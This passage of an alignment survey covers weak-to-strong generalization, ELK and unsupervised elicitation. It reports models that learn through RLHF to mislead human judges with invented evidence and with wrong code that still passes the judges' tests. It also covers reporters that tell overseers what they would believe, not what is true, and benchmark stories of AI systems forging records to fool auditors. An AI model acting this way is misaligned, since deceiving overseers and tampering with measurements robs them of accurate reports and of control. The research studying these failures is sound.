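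Human labelling errors may also be harder for a model to recognise as errors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) found that a finetuned language model is good at detecting wrong labels, which tend to be the ones it gives the lowest probability. The paper also introduced a way of adding realistic human errors to existing datasets, and found them harder to detect than artificial noise. If a model gives human errors a higher probability than random ones, it may also learn them more easily. Human errors may also be harder to detect because people make most of their mistakes on ambiguous examples, where a model would give any wrong label a higher probability.

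### Newer results with models as supervisors

Most research since 2023 still uses models as supervisors. It has confirmed that, besides the number of a supervisor's mistakes, their pattern matters, including how much they overlap with the student's own.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap, because two accurate models agree on most questions by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. An earlier measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

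$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the two models agree in this way on 91% of questions and chance would produce 82%, $k$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers.

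The similarity between supervisor and student before training had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's later improvement. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of different abilities and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even when the models come from different developers. This is a problem for plans in which one capable model supervises the next, because the supervised model is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made itself.

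The severity of mistakes also matters. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024) examined how models learn from flawed solutions to hard maths problems, and argues that the share of wrong final answers may be a poor guide to the quality of supervision for this kind of task. Two solutions can have the same wrong final answer even if one contains only a slip in arithmetic and the other makes no sense. The study therefore counted erroneous steps, meaning steps that are illogical or irrelevant given what came before.

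### Supervisors that rely on the background

Image classifiers are convenient for testing mistakes that follow a simple pattern. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. Such a classifier makes most of its mistakes on the minority of pictures where the animal and background don't match.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how students handle such mistakes. They used five pretrained vision models and four datasets, including one of water birds and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. In each experiment, they separately controlled the share of mismatched pictures in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor then labelled for the student.

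When the supervisor's training data were balanced, students gained more if their own data contained more mismatched pictures. When the supervisor had seen few or no mismatched pictures, students outperformed it on all four datasets when their own data were equally unbalanced, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. A supervisor that relies on the background probably mislabels many of the mismatched pictures, so adding them gives the student more wrong labels that all follow the same rule.

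Collecting a wider variety of cases made the student's advantage smaller here, though it is normally good advice. The same could happen to the company with the code reviewers if it added many unusual programs to the training data and the reviewers misjudged them all in the same way.

Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time, only on the examples where it was most confident. They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that limits the penalty for giving a label a low probability. If the student gives a label probability $p$, this loss is $(1-p^q)/q$. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.01$, the penalty is 1.8, compared with 4.6 for cross-entropy, so training pushes the student less strongly toward a wrong label that it rates as very unlikely.

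This raised accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average improvement for each dataset was between about 4% and 12% of the original accuracy. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language tasks without success, but hadn't combined it with this kind of selection. When the supervisor was biased, the selection tended to remove mismatched pictures, which suggests the method works partly by leaving out the cases where the supervisor's labels are worst.

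### Filtering the supervisor's labels

A more direct approach is to remove wrong labels before training the student. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but stopped helping once it reached 70% to 80%.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results with a small network that predicts whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's internal activations. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the filtered labels matched, and sometimes outperformed, students trained on correct labels. This is perhaps the best evidence so far that a student can avoid copying a model supervisor's errors. The method doesn't transfer easily to human supervisors, because nobody can read their internal activations. The network also has to learn to recognize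 wrong labels, and on superhuman tasks there may be no reliable examples to learn from.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) criticizes several common remedies for a biased supervisor, including confidence-based filtering and added noise, because they leave the training objective unchanged. A student trained to match its supervisor's outputs will still learn any systematic errors that these remedies don't remove.

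An overseer may also be unable to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct a mathematical example with two possible sets of correct answers. The supervisor makes the same predictions in both cases, and so does the trained student. Training lowers the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 under one set of answers but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 under the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases, but correct labels can. For the simple linear students they study, the number of labels needed doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation.

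### Results with human errors

Fewer experiments involve mistakes that people actually make. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) trained language models on unreliable demonstrations of a task, then on unreliable comparisons between answers. The models learned to imitate errors in the demonstrations and performed far worse than they could have with correct data. Direct preference optimization, a common method of training on comparisons, failed. Using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations and then training on the corrected data worked better. The same was true in a setting with more realistic human errors.

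*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about human judges. If the reward model has copied a human mistake, RLHF can train the assistant to produce outputs that trigger that mistake, because those outputs score highly.

Wen and colleagues tested two models with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. The researchers had reliable correct answers for both tasks but did not use them in the reward. For the question-answering task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' replies.

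The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of code to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's judgements.

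After training, 35 people recruited online judged the answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
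| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human judges approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

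These small models may have had little hidden ability to draw on. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers instead, their accuracy improved and they misled people far less often. The reward therefore caused at least part of the problem. More time might have helped the judges, though reviewers of a million-line program would be at a much greater disadvantage.

The judges might have caught the wrong answers with a probe if the models had represented those answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their own model.

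## Eliciting latent knowledge and the human simulator

Wen and colleagues knew which programs were wrong only because they had reliable tests that their judges never saw. Overseers of a more capable system might have no such tests, and would then depend on the system to report what it had done. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked how to train a model to report information that it uses but that its output doesn't reveal. This problem is usually called ELK.

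### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond with a camera and many mechanisms for stopping thieves. The mechanisms are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs them. Its main part is a neural network called the predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks good.

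Some actions have bad results that the camera doesn't show. For example, the system might let a thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leave with the real one. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor has to take the photograph into account. It therefore contains the information people need, but it outputs only predicted footage.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label only situations they understand, such as those in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones. This closely resembles weak-to-strong generalization with people as the weak supervisor, except that they label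 only the cases they are sure about.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues describe what the reporter might learn by imagining that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

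A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It answers by checking whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
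| Diamond in place | Yes, it's there | Yes, it's there | Yes |
| Diamond stolen on camera | No, it's gone | No, it's gone | Yes |
| Diamond stolen behind a photograph | No, it's gone | Yes, it's there | No |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, because the training data contain only the first two situations. The simulator of the code reviewers gained $H(e)$ bits per label from their error rate $e$. With perfect labels that gain is zero, so more labels of the same kind don't change the odds between the two reporters, and the result depends on which reporter is more salient.

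As with the code reviewers, mistakes in the labels give the simulator an advantage, but the direct translator stays ahead if it starts with a larger one. One wrong label in 1,000 gives a perfect simulator an advantage of about 11 bits, since $1{,}000 \times H(0.001) \approx 11.4$. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular explanation of the report, therefore goes too far when it claims that the AI will definitely learn to convince people that the diamond is safe if they reward some cases in which a thief has fooled them.

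### Why the simulator might be easier to learn

The translator seems simpler at first. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator only has to find that result and convert it into an answer, while the simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions. A penalty on complexity, which many training methods impose in some form, should therefore favour the translator.

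Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on how people reason, so it doesn't grow with the predictor, while the translator's complexity depends on how far the predictor's variables are from ours. If the predictor represents the room as physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it may have to go from fields to atoms to molecules, and so on up to people. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits to specify and each of these steps takes 1,000. The translator is then simpler than the simulator if there are nine steps and more complex if there are eleven.

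They admit that this example isn't realistic, but point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness. If the predictor has ten trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, the translator takes a long time even if it checks each one quickly, while the simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues are still more hopeful about this penalty, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work and the simulator has to reason from the footage. They think the translator might be faster if the training questions took a person enough work to answer, but they leave open whether anyone could build such a dataset.

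The human simulator may be a bigger problem for language models than for the predictor in the vault example. A predictor trained only on camera footage would have to learn from scratch how people reason, but a language model may already contain much of the simulator because of its pretraining, which may also make human supervisors easy to imitate.

### Remedies and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. Early in 2022, ARC invited proposals from the public. It received 197 and gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, according to its *ELK prize results*.

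One idea from the original report is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. The company with the code reviewers could do the same by paying programmers to plant flaws. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, including every software vulnerability that a human operator could find in the camera. This reporter would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that nobody knows.

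Another idea is to penalize the reporter for using the predictor's later calculations. This should favour the translator, because the predictor has to work out that the diamond is gone before it can work out what the camera will show. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter could therefore answer sooner than the translator by stopping once it established that either the diamond is safe or people will think so.

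Several entrants suggested rewarding reporters for varied answers. When two vaults produce identical footage but only one still contains the diamond, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the translator gives different ones. Training could favour reporters that give answers that are hard to predict, or that change their answers when the predictor's internal state changes.

ARC defeats this with a reporter that picks its answers partly at random. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the footage looks normal and people can't follow the actions, and that the diamond is gone in 100 of them. The translator answers "no" in those 100. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10%, a modified simulator could answer "no" in 10% of cases, chosen using the predictor's internal state as a random seed (an arbitrary number that determines a series of random choices). Its answers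 would vary as much as the translator's and change with the predictor's state, but only about 10 of its 100 "no" answers would be about empty vaults. It also does well in training, because people are certain about the training cases, so it has nothing to randomise.

A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would help much less. However, when people don't know the answer to a question, the reporter could use its "yes" or "no" as a code for unrelated information. Requiring consistent answers would make this much harder. ARC gave prizes to proposals that included such rules, because defeating them took an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

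None of these counterexamples shows that training *would* produce the bad reporter. They show that the proposed reward or penalty doesn't rule it out.

### Worst cases and measured results

For ELK, a single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, even if the situation it describes is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they worry that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning. Weak-to-strong research instead measures what happens when people train particular models in ordinary ways.

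The two programmes therefore define success differently. An ELK solution would have to work however training had shaped the model internally. It would also have to use about as much computation as ordinary training and leave the model about as good at its original task. The model must never give an answer when it clearly has the information to give a better one. Christiano and colleagues restrict this requirement to straightforward questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A model whose ontology has no counterpart for a human concept raises further problems. Christiano put the chance that such a solution is possible at perhaps 50%.

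In weak-to-strong research, success is a matter of degree. A method that raised PGR from 0.5 to 0.9 on many tasks would be a major advance. By ELK's standard, the same method would fail if its remaining errors included the hidden thefts. However, a method could fail ELK's test because it fails on a strange hypothetical predictor, and still work on every model anyone builds.

ELK also assumes the representation claim, since a wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model has the information to do better. Weak-to-strong researchers have to test that claim, for example by measuring the strong ceiling.

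Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already has to understand the situation. They don't claim that simple training will fail in practice.

### Whether models have only a few truth-like features

Collin Burns, who later led the original weak-to-strong study, offered a more optimistic view in 2022. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had just introduced a method for finding truth-like features in a model's activations without labelling individual statements. A truth-like feature is consistent in the way truth is. For instance, it takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

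Burns argued that a superhuman language model would probably represent only a few such features. One might be whether a statement is true according to the model, and another whether a person would call it true. If researchers could find all of them, they would only have to choose from a short list. Choosing between two candidates takes one bit of information, and choosing among even 1,024 takes only ten.

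He suggested using questions that no person can answer. On these, a prediction of what a person would say should be near 50–50, while the model's own belief should often be confident. This would be much easier than ruling out every possible human simulator, but it depends on several assumptions.

The first premise, that there are only a few candidates, doesn't follow from consistency. A network could store each of $d$ unrelated facts on its own axis, with the fact at one end and its negation at the other. There are $2^d$ ways to choose which end of each axis to call "true", and every one of them assigns opposite labels to each statement and its negation. A hundred facts give more than $10^{30}$ candidates.

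Real networks probably don't store facts like this, but they might store groups of beliefs separately, such as those typical of one political party. One reliable label could settle whether a group should be marked true or false, so people could still narrow down a large number of candidates if every group contained something they could check. A group of only uncheckable statements would remain ambiguous. The experiments on truth and preference probes also suggest that there are more than two candidates, because models can represent what a particular character believes or favours.

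A related problem is that the test for choosing between candidates relies on people being unsure, but people looking at the photograph of the diamond are confident and wrong. Researchers could get round this by applying the test to questions people know they can't answer, then using the chosen feature on the diamond. But a feature that represents "what a leading expert would say" might also give confident answers where ordinary people are unsure. The test can therefore rule out a simulation of an ordinary person without showing that the remaining candidate represents the model's belief.

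Burns's argument also depends on the model's belief being on the list. He acknowledged that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences, just as a game-playing system can have excellent concepts of its game but no words for them. But he argued that truth would help a model with prediction even on questions people can't answer. After a series of such questions with correct answers, the model would have to use what it knows to predict the next answer. This is reasonable, but it's a forecast about future models. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a person would call true and nothing beyond that.

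The disagreement with ELK's pessimistic cases is therefore mostly about how simply a model represents truth. If truth is a single direction in the activations, the direct translator is a weighted sum, which is far simpler than almost any simulator. If truth takes a long calculation to extract, it won't help that the list of truth-like features is short, because truth may not be on it.

### Representing what someone else believes

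A human simulator needs some representation of what people believe when they are wrong. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for one in the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained linear probes on the model's attention heads to detect whether the statement was true and whether the story's main character believed it.

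Many heads carried accurate information about what was true in the story. Most were no more accurate than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads represented both the truth and Noor's belief, as well as whether the two agreed.

Steering suggested that the model uses this information. When asked what a character believed, Mistral answered only 33% of questions correctly if the character had missed the change. Adding a direction for "the character believes this, but it's false" raised that to 66%, while a random direction made no difference. The belief direction also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% when the character had seen the change.

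So even a fairly small model can represent the truth and someone's mistaken belief separately. In Mistral, the truth was more widely available than the mistaken belief, which favors the direct translator. But GPT-4 answered 98% of the same false-belief questions correctly, so this advantage may not last in stronger models, which may represent mistaken beliefs much more easily. These stories also state every relevant fact, whereas a model overseeing a vault would have to infer both what happened and what people would believe about it.

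### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained in contexts where a model is truthful still finds the truth in contexts where it is not. They finetuned eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's labels for addition problems mark a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

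The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Two concepts fit Alice's labels equally well: "the correct answer" and "what the person named in the prompt would say". They differ only when the prompt names Bob. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when the questions weren't harder than the training ones. Results were also better with more capable base models.

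Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer on questions like those it had trained on. This resembles the ELK proposal to penalise the use of later calculations. The rule could fail in a case like that of the thief who rigs the camera, but it worked fairly well here.

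Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answers were untrustworthy, without working out the right answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was on new questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. Some of that separation may come from the different names in the prompts. On questions about capital cities, finetuning barely taught the models Bob's mistakes, yet the detector still scored 0.85 with one standard type of probe.

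These results are encouraging for the representation claim and show that a simple probe often finds the truth instead of the named person's answer. But the finetuning included correct answers for Alice, which may have made the right concept more prominent. Bob's mistakes also follow short rules, and his name in the prompt indicates when to expect them. Human overseers make more complicated mistakes, and nothing in the prompt indicates when they occur.

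### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original vault. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and then three measurements check whether the diamond is still there. One tests the hardest object in the vault, another tests the shiniest, and the third checks whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault.

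In easy programs, the measurements are always right. In hard programs, the robber may replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print the word "Diamond". All three measurements then pass even though the diamond is gone.

The model first learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Researchers then try to make it detect real diamonds, without correct labels for any of the hard programs. Those programs make up 20,000 of the 25,000 training examples, and in 10% of them all three measurements are wrong in this way. The obvious rival concept is "all the measurements will pass", which fits every easy program and fits the measurements on hard programs better than the truth does.

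The task was easy to learn from correct labels, so the strong ceiling was high. Without those labels, the techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of that ceiling. Another dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about AI systems that must reach a profit target. Some of these systems plan to forge bank records to fool an auditor. In both cases the researchers wrote or requested the tampering, so the results don't show whether a trained system would discover it on its own. They do show that even when a model can learn to recognise a missing diamond from correct labels, it can be hard to elicit that answer without them.

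Later work has tried other ways to elicit hidden information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas earlier methods trained a separate network to interpret the model's activations. This persona is a kind of reporter, and if it learned only from cases that people could judge, "reveal what the model knows" and "reveal what people would conclude" would again fit its training equally well. The secret word avoids this problem because the researchers chose it and can check the answer.

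## Finding the intended concept without reliable labels

For most questions put to a superhuman model, people would have no known correct answer to check its answer against. They might still have other evidence about which concept they mean. For instance, they know that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they can label easier questions correctly. Unsupervised elicitation uses constraints such as logical consistency in place of outside labels. In easy-to-hard generalization, researchers train a model on easy questions and hope it will also do well on hard ones.

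### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known early method of unsupervised elicitation is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from the 2022 paper on latent knowledge by Burns and colleagues. It trains a truth probe without true-or-false labels.

Researchers write out each yes-no question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version must be true and the other false. The versions also differ in their last word, which isn't the difference the researchers want. To remove it, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then converts what remains into a probability that the statement is true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

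$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term measures consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if both outputs are 0.5, and 0 if they are 1 and 0.

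CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true, because swapping all the probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the more accurate one, which uses correct labels, but only for one bit of information. They also suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the false group. Joining one statement from each group with "and" always produces a false statement, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one, provided the probe handles conjunctions correctly.

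CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered examples had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, and the result may not show that the model represented correct answers it didn't give.

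Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as CCS, without the consistency or confidence terms. They took this as a sign that truth is salient in these models. If so, most of the accuracy comes from pairing the statements, and the method depends on truth being the most prominent difference between the pairs.

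### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of a question 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it has an odd number. Its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. The same construction works for any division of the questions into two groups. A linear probe may not be able to make every such division, so in practice the result depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

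One test used probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by that word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. In another test, the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion of the text in question, but explained that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost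 half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave her wrong answers about companies, while PCA mostly gave the right ones.

Ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the models still represented the right answer. The failure was in choosing between concepts, as one would expect from the salience claim whenever a competing concept is more prominent.

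Future methods could require more than consistency between a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to rule out crude distractions like "Banana" but not the beliefs of simulated people, which would satisfy many of the same requirements. They also doubt Collin Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features. Representing the beliefs associated with different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. That seems right, and it means researchers would have many features to search through.

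### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the set:

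$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\big)$$

Suppose each example is a claim about which of two actions is more harmless. If the labels favour honesty over lying, and writing correct code over cheating on tests, they follow a concept the model recognises, so each label helps the model predict the other. If the labels favour honesty but also favour cheating on tests, each is harder for the model to predict from the other.

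Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as saying both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

A dataset of 2,560 examples has $2^{2560}$ possible sets of labels, too many to try. ICM starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score and the temperature $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being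 kept at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The search can therefore recover from bad initial labels. On one dataset, even starting with all wrong labels reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then trained the model on the labels it had produced. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for misconceptions and chat. The table compares the results with those from training on other labels and from CCS.

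| Task | Human or benchmark labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better chat response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

The human labels for chat came from one annotator per example, and the other figures in that column are for correct labels. Predicting a blogger's gender is the closest of these tasks to superhuman supervision, because people were right only 60% of the time. ICM reached nearly 80% without using their answers.

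The result on TruthfulQA is also encouraging. The dataset covers common misconceptions, yet the labels that were most coherent under the model were mostly true. The chat result is harder to interpret because the labels were scored by agreement with the majority of four people. ICM may have found the model's concept of what most people prefer, which is not necessarily the better response.

Llama models also did better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. In the experiments on imitation, by contrast, random mistakes were harmless. The results may differ because ICM's mistakes come from the strong model itself, so they are at least consistent with its own concept.

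Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 pairs of responses and no human labels. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores came from a different reward model, so they aren't independent evidence that people would have found the two assistants equally good. The unsupervised reward model was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 human labels, but more accurate than one trained on 512.

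ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers chose a concept the model had no reason to find. They pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the question revealed the preference, but it shows that a set of labels can be coherent without matching the intended concept.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why the choice depends on salience. It treats ICM and several related methods as a search for the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability, which is also the set it can describe in the fewest bits. Without labels from the code reviewers, predicting their mistakes gives a simulator of them no advantage. But "what a reviewer would say" is also a coherent concept, and ICM would still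 choose it if the model could describe it more briefly than security.

### Correct labels for easier questions

People can rule out some rival concepts with labels they trust. The company could train the model only on its reviewers' verdicts on programs that everyone understands, and hope that the concept carries over to difficult ones.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions gave models between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that they got from training on hard ones. For example, if a model scores 50% on hard questions without training, 80% after training on hard questions and 74% after training on easy ones, the easy questions gave it 24 of the 30 points, or 80% of the improvement. Training on easy questions could even give better results than training on hard ones when labels for the hard questions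 contained more mistakes or cost more to collect.

The share recovered may fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough. The study was also limited to questions that people had reliably answered, and some of those answers may have been in the models' pretraining data.

The results for chess were less encouraging. In an appendix to the original weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, rated at most 1,200 in one experiment and 900 in another. The models became good at easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones, defined as those rated above 2,000. Easy puzzles may be solvable by a habit, such as looking for an immediate checkmate, that doesn't help in difficult positions. However, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a model.

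### Tests under less favourable conditions

In most of these studies, the datasets contain no feature more salient than truth, have about as many true examples as false ones, and include only questions the model can answer. Real problems may lack these properties. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lacked each property in turn.

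They tested CCS, PCA, direct prompting and an easy-to-hard probe trained only on comparisons of numbers. They also tested bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, and they answered without writing out their reasoning.

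The researchers added a salient distraction to pairs of solutions to maths problems by writing in the prompt that a professor had given the answer found in one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution instead changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on how salient the distraction is.

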